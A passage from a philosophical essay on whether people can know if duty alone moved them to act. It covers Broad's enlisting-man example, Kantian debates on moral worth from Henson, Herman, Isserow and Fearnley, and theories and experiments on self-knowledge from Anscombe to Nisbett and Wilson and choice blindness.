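- Nothing but conscience favoured handing in the earlier wallets. If he hoped for a reward, they do not show what conscience could do alone.
- He remembers his failures as well as his successes. With one forgotten failure, the figure drops to 5/7, or about 71%.
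- The uniform prior is reasonable. A prior that favours values of *p* near 0 and 1, on the ground that people tend to be consistent, could give a higher figure.

The 5/6 is also only about whether conscience was sufficient. To find out whether it was necessary, he needs occasions when an equally demanding act would have impressed his friends but he saw no duty to do it. If there were four such occasions and he declined each time, he can be 5/6 sure, by the same method, that their admiration alone would not have been enough. If the two results are independent, he can be 25/36, or about 69%, sure of both.

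This evidence counts against Broad's argument only where such a record exists. Under a uniform prior, a person must have acted rightly on all of eighteen occasions just to reach 95% confidence that duty was a sufficient motive. Few people who enlisted in 1940 can have had even four occasions to face comparable danger out of duty with no one to impress.

Most of the evidence is also available without introspection. The man remembers what he did with the wallets, and a lost-property office may have a record of it. He may need to introspect to check that he had no other motive, but anyone who knew the same facts could do the rest of the calculation. Hubacher Haerle points out that people can also learn about their motives from friends, therapy and diaries, and compares this to the way science draws on several methods. On this view, working out one's motives may take a lot of effort without often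 ending in failure.

### Whether other people are worse placed

Broad also claims that another person's action must be harder still to judge. This would follow if the agent had all of an observer's evidence and more, and judged it at least as well. The agent often does have more evidence. He knows what he was thinking at the recruiting office and how strong his fear felt, and unlike an observer, he does not have to wonder whether his account is a lie.

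The agent has evidence that an observer lacks, but he may not judge it as well. Interacting motives, the choice of a comparison and preemption make the question hard for anyone, but judging with the motive still in place is mainly a problem for the agent. An observer need not share the man's dislike of being thought a coward, and usually has less at stake. An observer may also know how other people behaved in similar situations, and can use the record of the four wallets as well as the man can. Whether the agent's extra evidence outweighs his bias is an empirical question, which experimenters can study by comparing people's predictions about themselves with their predictions about others.

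How well an observer can judge the counterfactual probably depends on who the observer is. A friend of twenty years may have better grounds than the man himself, while a stranger who meets him once will usually have worse. Broad was pessimistic about tribunals of strangers. He may be right if a tribunal must be very strongly convinced, but one that only has to find a claim more likely true than not could accept it with 64% confidence.

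## Whether a sufficient sense of duty earns moral credit

Broad called an overdetermined action semi-conscientious and left open how much credit the agent deserves for it. Philosophers treat that as a question about moral worth, the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing from the right motive. Much of the discussion starts from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which holds that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty.

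*Primary texts for Kantian ethics* includes a translation of Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same prices as everyone else. In a buyers' market he may do this just to avoid losing customers, and then he earns no moral credit for his honesty. Kant also describes a man who helps people because he wants to. He earns no moral credit either, until he becomes so depressed that he takes no joy in helping but still does it from duty.

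Kant objects that the motives of profit and sympathy lead to right actions only in favourable conditions. In *Kant on Moral Worth*, Simmons (1989) gives the example of a shopkeeper who starts to cheat once she has cornered the market. He also quotes the poet Schiller's joke at Kant's expense, in which a man who enjoys serving his friends worries that he is not virtuous and is told to try despising them.

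The joke assumes that enjoyment cancels the credit even when a sense of duty is also present. Kant's examples don't settle this, because the shopkeeper acts only for profit, and the helper acts first from sympathy alone and then from duty alone. In *What Kant might have said* (1979), Richard Henson pointed out that duty and inclination can each be enough to produce the same action, a possibility Kant seems not to have noticed.

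### Battle citations and fitness reports

Henson distinguished two things that Kant might have meant by moral worth, and named them after two kinds of military praise. An agent earns a "battle citation" if duty prevails without any help from inclination, as in Kant's example of the depressed man. He earns a good "fitness report" if respect for duty was present and would have sufficed, whatever other motives he had. Someone who gladly helps a friend can earn a good fitness report if he would have helped from duty alone.

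Barbara Herman replied to Henson in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981). She agreed that his distinction would clear Kant of the charge that he thought it better not to want to do one's duty. But she thought the battle metaphor was exaggerated, since people ordinarily act from a moral motive in the face of temptation.

A fitness report depends only on whether duty was sufficient. In the invented numbers from earlier, a man whose conscience has a strength of 7 against an opposition of 5 earns the report whether his concern for his reputation is 2 or 6. Broad put these two cases in different classes. Henson's verdict seems fairer, since it would be strange to give a man less credit for his sense of duty because he also cared a lot about his friends' opinion.

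Giving credit is less plausible when the sense of duty played no part in the action. The man who meant to enlist on Friday out of duty, but went on Wednesday because a friend had shamed him, also had a sufficient sense of duty. Simmons distinguishes the worth of a person from the worth of an action. On his reading of Kant, a parent who feeds her child from love, but stands ready to do it on principle if love fails, has moral worth even though her action does not. One could similarly credit the man for his readiness to enlist from duty, but not for enlisting on Wednesday.

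### Where Henson and Herman disagree

Herman objected that an agent may have a sufficient sense of duty only because his other motives happen to support it. As Isserow (2022) summarises the objection in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, someone moved by both duty and sympathy may act rightly when the two agree, but may act wrongly when sympathy favours the wrong action.

Suppose the shopkeeper's sense of duty has a strength of 4 and her interest in profit a strength of 6. She also dislikes a particular customer, which gives her a motive of strength 2 to overcharge him.

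| Situation | For an honest price | Against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, as things are | Duty 4, profit 6 | Dislike 2 | Honest |
| Profit does not depend on the price | Duty 4 | Dislike 2 | Honest |
| She has cornered the market | Duty 4 | Dislike 2, profit 6 | Cheats |

The second row is Broad's test of sufficiency. The shopkeeper passes it and so earns the kind of moral credit called a "fitness report." Herman objects that the shopkeeper's sense of duty was strong enough only because profit did not conflict with it, as it does in the third row.

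According to Simmons, Herman considered requiring a moral motive that prevails over any competing inclination, and so would also prevail in the third row, but rejected the idea because only a virtuous person has such a motive. She required instead that duty be the "primary" motive, the one that determined how the agent acted. If the shopkeeper sets an honest price because she thinks overcharging wrong, her action has moral worth, even though she would also have done it for profit. Her action has no moral worth if she does it for profit, even though duty would have been enough. Henson gives the shopkeeper a good fitness report in both cases.

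A shopkeeper who acts from duty today might still cheat as a monopolist, so some luck seems to remain in Herman's account. She accepted that chance can affect the strength of both the moral motive and its competitors, but she held that this affects only who is able to act in a morally worthy way. She was concerned with how the motive is linked to the action. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, she wrote that a moral motive must give the agent "an interest in the moral rightness of his actions". When a shopkeeper with that interest acts rightly, it is no accident, because she was trying to, whereas a shopkeeper who was trying to make money acts rightly only because honesty happens to be profitable.

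Herman thought that sympathy was as unreliable a motive as profit. In her example, a sympathetic person wants to help someone struggling with a heavy load, even though the load is art stolen from a museum. The Pomona College notes object that a sympathetic person can also feel for the victims of the theft, and that people have done horrible things because they thought it was their duty. Isserow reports a similar point by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, that someone who wants to do right may still help the thief if he wrongly believes that his duty to help others outweighs his duty to respect property. Wanting to do right therefore leads reliably to right action only if the agent also knows what is right.

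Herman also has to explain how the shopkeeper can have the profit motive without acting on it. Kantians usually reply that an inclination is only an "incentive" until the agent chooses it as her reason. Isserow doubts that this reply helps with Schiller's joke, because under it a man may feel affection for his friends but still gets no credit if he acts on that affection.

Simmons criticises both Henson and Herman for treating duty as a pull with a certain strength. On his reading, Kant was interested in the maxim, or principle, on which the agent acts. One shopkeeper's maxim is always to be honest, and another's is to be honest unless honesty is unprofitable. They charge the same prices under competition, but a shopkeeper who would have cheated that day if she had had a monopoly was acting on the second maxim all along. If she cheats a year later, she may simply have changed, and her earlier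 honesty keeps its worth. Simmons concedes that this raises the question of how to tell a change of heart from earlier insincerity.

### Whether credit depends on what would have happened

Paulina Sliwa, another defender of Kant's view, deals with mistaken beliefs about duty by requiring the agent to know that the action is right. Isserow argues in her 2019 paper that this brings counterfactuals back in, because someone who knows something could not easily have been mistaken about it. She describes John, who sees a child drowning but is unsure whether a rescue would violate duties to himself. He is justifiably a little more confident that he ought to save her than that he ought not to, and he does. He does not know that the rescue is right, so on Sliwa's view it has no moral worth, which seems harsh.

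A right action is robust if the agent would also have acted rightly in a range of other circumstances. Isserow concludes that a right action can be non-accidental without being robust. Suppose an owner dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. It does not matter that she would have stayed on the bank if the dog had been a Great Dane. It does seem to matter if she would have stayed there with nobody watching, but Isserow thinks this matters only as evidence that the owner wanted applause and that the dog's need played no part in her decision.

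In her view, the agent must care about the action's rightness, or about the features that make it right, for its own sake. The agent must also act competently, which requires a justified belief that the action is right. John has both this concern and this belief. Cara wants to do her duty but flips a coin to decide whether to give to famine relief, so she has the right concern but no such belief.

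The inference in the poodle case is less secure when motives are mixed. If concern for the dog and desire for applause each had a strength of 3 against a fear of 5, the rescuer would not have jumped without an audience, but she also would not have jumped for applause alone, so the dog's need did play a part. Isserow leaves aside actions done from a mix of laudable and less laudable motives, so we cannot tell from her account how much credit this rescuer deserves, or how much the man who enlists from both duty and fear of contempt deserves.

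### Good motives in normal circumstances

*Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives* (Fearnley 2022) addresses mixed motives. Fearnley starts from the view, defended by Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits, that agents deserve credit for responding to the reasons that make an action right, such as the suffering it relieves, whether or not they think of the action as a duty. Her example is a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to help the poor and to help her career, when either motive alone would have led her to volunteer.

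Fearnley argues that if every action done from both duty and another motive earned credit, we would praise people who did right by luck. If none did, someone who helps a friend move house because he promised and because he enjoys it would get no credit. She therefore gives credit only if the agent acted for the right reasons and would have done so in a range of *normal* circumstances. The wider that range, the more credit she thinks the agent deserves.

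The relevant circumstances have to be normal, not just similar to the actual ones, because a small change can make an action much harder. Aisha runs a marathon for charity, but she would not have run it if she had tripped at the start and broken her ankle. That could easily have happened, but it would have been abnormal, so it does not reduce her credit. Press criticism of politicians is normal, so it counts against the volunteer if she would have stayed at home on learning that newspapers planned to call her a hypocrite. Fearnley supposes that the volunteer's concern for the poor is feeble and that she would fail in many such situations, and so gives her no credit.

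This verdict depends on making the career motive oppose the good one, as in the third row of the shopkeeper's table. Ferguson proposed removing the career motive instead, for example by supposing that the press ignores the visit. Fearnley replies that the politician treats her career as a reason for acting, so it is fair to ask what she would do if it counted against volunteering. That is a fair test of her commitment to the poor, but it is harder to see why it should decide whether their need moved her that day.

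Fearnley also applies her view to two colleagues who each give a £500 bonus to charity. Kirke's good motive has a strength of 50 and his desire to keep the money 49, while Lola's good motive has a strength of 40 and she feels no temptation. Fearnley denies that Kirke deserves more credit for his stronger motive. She thinks he deserves little if he would have kept the money had he been hungry or forgotten his banking password. His good motive exceeds his temptation by only 1, while Lola's exceeds hers by 40, so credit seems to depend more on this margin than on the strength of the good motive. Anyone who thinks people deserve extra credit for overcoming temptation will reject this.

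Critics deny that what someone would have done in other circumstances can settle whether she deserves credit for what she did. Markovits imagines a dog-lover who risks her life for strangers but would have abandoned them if her dog had been in danger too. Fearnley answers that such a coincidence would be abnormal. That answer is harder to give to Isserow's example, in which a woman holds a stranger's baby to help the stranger board a train but would have refused if she had been wearing an expensive blouse, because wearing good clothes is normal. Fearnley could still give the woman credit if the woman would have helped on most other days, but Fearnley admits that she cannot say exactly how many circumstances are enough.

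Fearnley agrees with Isserow that counterfactuals do not themselves give an action its worth. She uses them to measure how robust the good motive was, whereas Isserow treats them as evidence of whether it moved the agent at all. Her test also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because it requires the agent to act *for the right reasons* in the other circumstances as well. A man in 1940 would presumably have faced his friends' contempt in most normal circumstances. Even if he would have enlisted in all of them, we would still have to ask which motive moved him in each.

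### Duty as a check on other motives

Other Kantians treat duty as a secondary motive, one that limits which other motives an agent acts on, so that it does not compete with sympathy. Isserow distinguishes two versions of this view, using the example of Beth, who helps her friend John move house because he needs help and she promised to help him. On the "filter" model, which Isserow attributes to Philip Stratton-Lake, Beth acts on these reasons only because she judges that helping is right. On the "bodyguard" model, which Isserow draws from Paul Benson, Beth need not think about whether helping is right. Her conscience becomes active only if something alerts her that she may be about to act wrongly, such as news that a disaster relief effort needs her medical skills.

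These models are appealing partly because they let people act directly from love. Bernard Williams discussed a husband who can save only one of two drowning people, his wife or a stranger, and who saves his wife only after satisfying himself that this is permissible. The husband seems to have had what Williams called "one thought too many".

Isserow thinks that the filter model does not solve this problem, because Beth still checks that helping John is right before she goes. She objects to requiring this check of everyone, though she doesn't think it would deprive Beth of credit. Parents who rightly make a sacrifice for their child deserve credit even if they would have made it had it been wrong. Young children who act kindly before they fully grasp moral concepts may deserve credit too.

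The bodyguard model avoids the extra thought, but Isserow argues that a conscience that stays asleep is irrelevant to the credit. She compares it to a student who does none of the work on a joint project, then assures his partner that he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. Benson replies that without such a commitment the agent does right only by accident, and he requires it to be strong enough to overcome contrary motives in other situations. Isserow's counterexample is a thoroughly selfish man who, overcome by compassion for once, runs into a collapsing building to save a child. He surely deserves credit, however weak his general commitment to morality. (This example tells less against Fearnley, who measures the strength of the motive on the day.)

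A man who enlists only because he fears his friends' contempt would earn no moral credit on the view that duty serves as a check, at least in Stratton-Lake's version. Stratton-Lake requires the primary motive to be a reason that makes the action right, so Beth would get no credit for helping John if she did it to impress him. The man's conscience might have stopped him from enlisting in a war he thought wrong, but his friends' contempt is still not a good reason to enlist in this one.

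### What an agent must know to claim credit

To claim a fitness report, the enlisting man needs to know only that his sense of duty would have been enough to make him enlist, whereas a battle citation requires him to know that no other motive helped it. If he is 80% sure that duty would have been enough, he can be 80% sure that he earned the fitness report. The earlier figure of 64% was for conscience being both sufficient and necessary.

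On Herman's view, a man who enlisted must know which motive determined his action to know whether he deserves moral credit, and it does not help to know that either motive could have determined it. If Simmons is right about Kant, the man must know the principle he acted on, including any exceptions he has never had occasion to make. Isserow would require him to know that a moral concern moved him and that he had good grounds for thinking enlistment right. He can check his grounds by recalling what he read and whom he consulted, but he cannot find out this way whether the concern moved him.

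On Benson's view, the man who enlisted must know whether his conscience would have stopped him if enlisting had been wrong. Fearnley's view requires the most counterfactual knowledge, since he must judge how he would have acted, and for what reasons, in many circumstances. But his past conduct may also help him most on this view, because the ordinary occasions when he sacrificed something to do right are a sample of the circumstances that matter. The same record is weaker evidence on Herman's view, since a man who has often acted from duty may still have enlisted to please his friends.

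## Philosophical accounts of knowing one's own motives

On Kant's view, the enlisting man could never be certain that he had acted from duty. Anscombe argued that people normally know what they are doing, and why, without having to find out. More recently, Peter Carruthers and Eric Schwitzgebel have argued that people know their own minds much less well than they suppose. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different things the man might know.

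### Kant on hidden motives

In the *Groundwork*, Kant says experience cannot show with complete certainty, even in a single case, that someone acted purely from duty. Suppose the man examines himself as hard as he can and finds no motive except duty that "could have been powerful enough" to make him enlist. Kant thinks he still cannot rule out a "covert impulse of self-love" as the real cause, because people like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they had. *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue* (Halper, 2023) pairs this passage with a later one from the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant writes that an agent cannot see how much pure moral content his disposition had in any deed.

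Broad's argument is about motives that the agent knows he had, so Kant's doubt about unnoticed motives is an additional one. The man whose conscience has a strength of 7 and whose concern for his reputation has a strength of 2, against an opposition of 5, might also have an unnoticed wish for adventure with a strength of 4. His other motives for enlisting would then total 6, enough for him to enlist without any sense of duty. His conscience would be sufficient but not necessary, and he would be wrong to call his action predominantly conscientious. An overlooked motive can also mislead him about how strong his conscience was. If he sees only another motive of 2 against an opposition of 5, he will infer from having enlisted that his conscience supplied more than 3, when it may have supplied almost nothing.

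Kant rules out only complete certainty, so the man could still be 95% sure. But Kant allows no exceptions, whereas Broad says only that a very strong conviction is seldom justified.

Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, finds two obstacles to self-knowledge in Kant. A person cannot observe the ground of his own maxims by looking inward, and he is prone to deceive himself about how pure they are. Ware thinks self-deception is the greater threat, because someone who gives up introspection and judges himself by his conduct can still deceive himself when interpreting that conduct. Kant proposed a similar way of judging oneself in his 1793 book on religion. A man whose conduct has steadily improved since he resolved to be good may infer, though only as a conjecture, that his disposition has improved too. Ware asks how long the improvement must last. A man who reforms on the day he learns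 he will die within the week would not have time to build up such a record. Kant also suggested comparing a person's conduct before and after the resolution, which might reveal a large change quickly, but the person making the comparison wants a favourable verdict.

Scholars also disagree about how far Kant's pessimism extends. Halper argues that it applies only to knowing that one acted from duty, because that is the question Kant is discussing whenever he says that motives are hidden. Halper attributes this limit to Kant's view that we can have no theory of how a moral principle, which lies outside the world of experience, causes an action within it. Acting from vanity poses no such problem, so the man could discover that he enlisted to impress his friends, but never that he enlisted from duty. He also could not prove that he acted from duty by ruling out vanity, because further reflection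 may still reveal vanity, however long he has looked without finding it.

This asymmetry is harder to defend when motives are mixed. The man may well find out that he wanted to impress his friends. But to know that he would have enlisted for that reason alone, he has to judge what he would have done without his sense of duty, which is no easier than judging what he would have done without his vanity.

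Berg (2020), in *Kant on moral self opacity*, takes nearly the opposite view to Halper's. She argues that, for Kant, someone who acts from duty is conscious of the moral law determining his will. Acting from duty would therefore become unintelligible if we could not know the grounds of our actions. Halper replies that someone can be fully conscious of his duty when he acts and still not know that this consciousness produced the action. Thinking about the moral law can make him feel respect for it, and he may then act from another motive.

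### What conscience can be certain of

Kant thought that motives are hidden, but in his later works he insisted that an erring conscience is "an absurdity". The two claims are compatible if conscience does not judge motives. In an essay of 1791, he wrote that a person can be wrong in believing he is right, but not about whether he believes it. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he allowed that a person can be mistaken about whether something is a duty, but not about whether he has submitted the question to his practical reason.

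Knappik and Mayr (2019), in *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity*, argue that Kant changed his view of conscience around 1790. In his lectures of the 1770s and 1780s, conscience judges actions, and it can be wrong about the facts or about the moral law. In the later works, it judges only the agent's own judging, including whether he examined the question diligently. They admit that Kant sometimes still wrote of conscience as a judge of actions, and they treat one such passage as left over from his earlier view.

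Most commentators think that conscience, as Kant describes it, also checks whether an action lived up to the agent's moral judgement. Knappik and Mayr object that this check would often require knowledge of motives. Someone who tells a friend that his paper is no good does nothing wrong if he does it to save the friend from embarrassment, but he acts wrongly if he does it because he enjoys the friend's discomfort. To be sure that he had lived up to his own judgement, he would have to be sure which motive he had, and Kant denied that he could be sure of this.

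Kant's claim that no one can be wrong about having examined a question diligently may still seem odd. Knappik and Mayr explain it by the special standard he set for moral judgements. A person makes one only if he is certain, which means that, as far as he can tell, reason obliges him to judge as he does. They imagine a soldier ordered by his officer to imprison non-combatants. If the soldier knows that the officer may lack the authority to give this order, but has not thought the matter through, he lacks that certainty and can tell that he lacks it. Knappik and Mayr argue that anyone with this kind of certainty has been diligent enough, so a person who can tell that he is certain can also tell that he has been diligent enough. They still think Kant's claim is too broad.

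Ware defends the claim more simply, by pointing out that nobody can critically assess his duties unconsciously. Knappik and Mayr reply that this shows only that a person who makes a careful assessment is aware of it, not that a person who believes he made one really did. A man who wants to stay at home might run through a few weak arguments for enlisting and persuade himself that he has considered the matter fully.

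If Kant is right, the enlisting man can be certain that he asked himself whether he ought to enlist and concluded that he should. This bears on Broad's first two conditions for a conscientious action, which concern the agent's reflection and conclusion, but the third, which concerns the role of his motive, remains as uncertain as before.

### Butler on self-deceit

Kant thought that people flatter themselves about their motives. Joseph Butler had already tried to explain how they do this in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). His sermon on self-deceit begins with the biblical story of King David, who committed adultery with Bathsheba and had her husband killed. The prophet Nathan told David about a rich man who had many flocks but took a poor man's only lamb. David angrily condemned the rich man, and Nathan replied, "Thou art the man."

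David knew what he had done and knew that such things were wrong, but partiality towards himself kept him from judging his own act by that standard. Butler thought people deceive themselves in this way mainly by not attending to the parts of their conduct they would rather not judge. Such self-deception is easiest where the line between right and wrong is vague. For example, nobody can say exactly where strict justice ends and oppression begins, so an oppressor can usually persuade himself that he is merely being strict.

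The same habit can hide a motive. The enlisting man can hide his from himself without inventing a false story, simply by thinking often about his duty and seldom about his friends. Butler's remedy was to imagine someone else in one's place. If a neighbour had enlisted the day after his friends mocked him, the man would probably suspect that shame was part of the reason, and he should be just as ready to suspect it in himself. This corrects for his partiality, but he may still not know what the neighbour would have done if nobody had mocked him.

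### Knowing one's reason without observation

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe started from ordinary questions about what people are doing. If we ask a man why he is sawing a plank, he can usually tell us at once, without having watched himself to find out, that he is making a shelf. She called this knowledge without observation and compared it to the way we normally know, without looking, whether our legs are bent.

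She illustrated how such knowledge differs from an observer's with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's record is wrong. But if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. An intention resembles the shopper's list. When the man says that he is going to the recruiting office to enlist, he is expressing an intention rather than a theory about where he is heading.

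Later philosophers have tried to explain how people could know their attitudes and reasons in a similar way. Gareth Evans observed that someone asked whether he believes there will be a third world war thinks about the state of the world rather than searching his mind for a belief. Richard Moran built on this idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), arguing that people can often answer questions about their own attitudes by making up their minds. On accounts of this kind, a man who wants to know why he is enlisting can consider the reasons in favor of enlisting. If he decides to enlist because it is his duty, then that is his reason, and he knows it because he has just made that decision.

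This works best when only one consideration favours the action. The enlisting man could see two, that it was his duty and that it would keep his friends' respect. If he considers what favoured enlisting, he will find both but not learn which one he acted on. If he made an explicit decision, he can say that he decided on the basis of duty and gave no weight to his friends' opinion. But shame can draw a person towards an action even if he refuses to count it as a reason, and he would not discover this by reviewing what he thought the good reasons were. Years later, he may also mistake what now seems to him to favour enlisting for what he had in mind in 1940.

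Anscombe held that giving a motive such as admiration or friendship puts an action in a certain light, and that it is notoriously difficult to say whether that light is a true one. Her claim that people know what they are doing without observation therefore does not imply that they have the same authority about everything that moved them.

### Self-interpretation and unreliable introspection

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers argues that people learn about their own decisions and judgements with the same mental faculty that they use to understand others. They interpret evidence, including their behaviour and circumstances. He thinks they also have privileged access to their feelings, mental images and inner speech, which serve as further evidence, but not to the decisions and judgements themselves. If the words "I must go, it's my duty" run through the man's head on his way to the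 recruiting office, he still has to interpret them, since they might express his reason for going or merely be an attempt to make himself feel better.

Carruthers argues that people do not notice they are interpreting themselves because the faculty that does the interpreting works on the simplifying assumption that a mind has direct access to itself. An invented explanation can therefore feel just like a correct one. He cites Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which people misreported what had influenced them, and studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When experimenters flashed the instruction "Walk!" to the right hemisphere of one such patient, he stood up and started to leave. They asked him why, and he said he was going to get a Coke. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had not received the instruction.

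That patient's case shows that someone can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" promptly and sincerely and still be wrong about what made him get up. It does not show how often other people make similar errors, because his brain was unusual. He was less clearly wrong about his purpose. By the time he answered, he may have intended to fetch a drink, even though this was not why he had stood up.

Schwitzgebel questions a different kind of self-knowledge, arguing in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people are often wrong even about their current conscious experience. In one example, his wife tells him as he washes the dishes that he seems angry about having to do it. He looks inward and sincerely denies it, but he thinks she may well read his face better than he reads his own mind. People also tend to think they see a wide area in sharp detail, although most change their minds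 when they try to identify a playing card held away from the centre of their vision.

A mistake about an experience is not necessarily a mistake about a motive. But the enlisting man may rely on how things felt to judge how frightened or ashamed he was, and Schwitzgebel's examples suggest that he may misjudge both. Similarly, Broad noted that people may mistake fear of being found out for remorse, or malice for righteous indignation. They notice a strong feeling but wrongly attribute it to conscience.

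### Knowing one's reason and knowing whether it was enough

If Anscombe's followers are right, the man knows without evidence that he enlisted because it was his duty. Imagine two such men who both face opposition of strength 5. One has a conscience of strength 7 and a concern for his reputation of strength 2, while the other has strengths of 3 and 4. Both decide on the ground of duty and can truthfully give it as their reason, but only the first would have enlisted without any concern for his reputation. Since both know the same thing about their reasons, neither can tell from that knowledge whether he would have done so.

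Someone who defends first-person authority can therefore accept Broad's conclusion, because the agent may have authority over which consideration he acted on but not over whether it would have been enough on its own. Schwitzgebel need not object, since his examples mainly concern experiences. Carruthers disagrees with Anscombe's followers, because he thinks the agent has to interpret himself even to know which consideration he acted on. But if Carruthers is right, the agent has authority over neither, and still has to answer Broad's question by some other means.

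The two kinds of knowledge may seem impossible to separate so neatly, because acting for a reason already involves causation. Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason for an action and do it, but not *for* that reason. The most natural account of the difference is that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. If so, the man who says he enlisted because it was his duty is making a causal claim, and it is unclear how he could know it without evidence.

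Davidson thought that people normally know their reasons without evidence but can be wrong about them. In his example, someone wants to spare Charles pain and also wants Charles out of the way. This person may be mistaken about which motive made him act, particularly as only one of them pleases him. The enlisting man is in the same position, so on Davidson's view a person's authority about his own motives is weakest in the cases that interested Broad.

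Even if the man knows that his sense of duty was a cause, Broad's two questions remain open. Philosophers who follow Anscombe often reject Davidson's view and hold that explaining an action by a reason is different from naming its cause. Their view makes it easier to see how an agent could know his reason without evidence, but he can then infer even less from that knowledge about what he would have done without one of his motives.

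A man about to enlist from duty can ask himself whether he would go even if his friends did not care, and answer by resolving that he would. Moran discusses an example of Jean-Paul Sartre's that shows why such a resolution does not fully settle whether duty would be enough. A gambler has sincerely resolved to stop, but when he returns to the table he sees that his resolution cannot hold him unless he keeps to it. He can renew it, but to know whether he will keep it, he also has to consider how often he has broken such resolutions before. The man who enlisted in 1940 cannot even renew his resolution, because he is asking about a choice he never had to make.

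## Experiments on how well people report the causes of their choices

Experimenters vary one factor that might affect a choice, so that some people face it and others do not. The choices of the group that did not face the factor show roughly what the other group would have done without it, although nobody can rerun the enlisting man's own choice in 1940 without his friends. The experimenters measure how much the two groups' choices differ, then ask people what influenced them and compare the answers with the measured effect.

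### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

The experiments that Carruthers cites come from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made any difference.

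In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

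People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. For some of them, the experimenters cut a passage describing the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the extract's impact.

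Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about an influence judge whether it is a plausible cause of that sort of response, using theories shared within their culture, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. If so, outsiders should give the same answers. Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. They varied whether the file mentioned each of four things: that she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee during the interview and had been in a car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how each of the five factors had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted the effects from a brief description of each factor.

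A correlation of 1 in the table means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy with clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers' reports about intelligence were accurate, but so were the outsiders' predictions, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that a good academic record suggests intelligence, so the outsiders could predict its effect. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. In their results, people's reports did not meet this standard for privileged access.

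They accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that others do not, including what they are attending to, feeling and planning to do. They doubted whether people can tell what those thoughts and feelings caused.

### What a group effect shows about one person

The word-pair experiment shows why it is hard to prove that any one person's report is false. Out of a hundred students who had learnt the relevant pair, about twenty named Tide. About ten of them would have named it anyway, assuming the pair stopped nobody from naming it. So if all twenty deny that the pair made them say "Tide", about half of them are right. The experiment measures an effect on the group, so it can't identify which students the pair affected.

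Nisbett and Wilson had a partial answer. When they asked directly, about a third of the students said that the word pairs had probably had an effect. For each target word, they divided the number of students who said the pair had influenced them by the estimated number it had influenced. The result ranged from 0% for some words to 244% for another. If the students' reports had been accurate, it would have been near 100% for every word, so many students must have been wrong, though we cannot say which ones.

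The correlations from the job-applicant experiment are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each compares averages for only five factors, so a correlation near zero could easily have arisen by chance even if people had considerable insight. We also can't determine from averages how many of the readers were wrong.

A person's report can also be true but incomplete. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the factors they studied may often have been "merely necessary and not sufficient causes", and that people may have been right to name something else as more important. Someone might name Tide because her mother used it and also because she had just memorised "ocean" and "moon", when neither would have been enough alone. Her explanation would leave out the word pair, but what she says about her mother would be true. An experiment that varies only the word pair shows whether the pair was necessary,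 but does not test her claim about her mother.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that their new data could reflect demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter wants to hear. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that people might deny the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner also thought that the comparison with outsiders confounded the test. Two people can give the same answer for different reasons, so an outsider's good guess does not prove that the participant was guessing too. The psychologist Peter White later judged the original proposal untestable because nobody could establish how much introspection contributes to a report.

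The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stocking experiment. It holds that introspection is about the process of deciding, while the experiment tested knowledge of what caused that process. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings and finding the last pair smoothest without knowing that its position made it seem so. This defends introspection but makes it less useful to the enlisting man, who wants to know about causes. But it also shows that his case differs from the shopper's, because he already knows of both the motives he is asking about. The position of the stockings was not a motive, since nobody regarded it as a point in their favour.

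### Choice blindness

Another way to test reports is to ask people to explain a choice they did not make. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which people looked at pairs of photographs of women and picked the face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter showed them the chosen photograph again and asked why they had chosen it. On some of these trials, the experimenter used a conjuror's trick with two cards to show them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed at most 26% of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The experimenters call this failure choice blindness.

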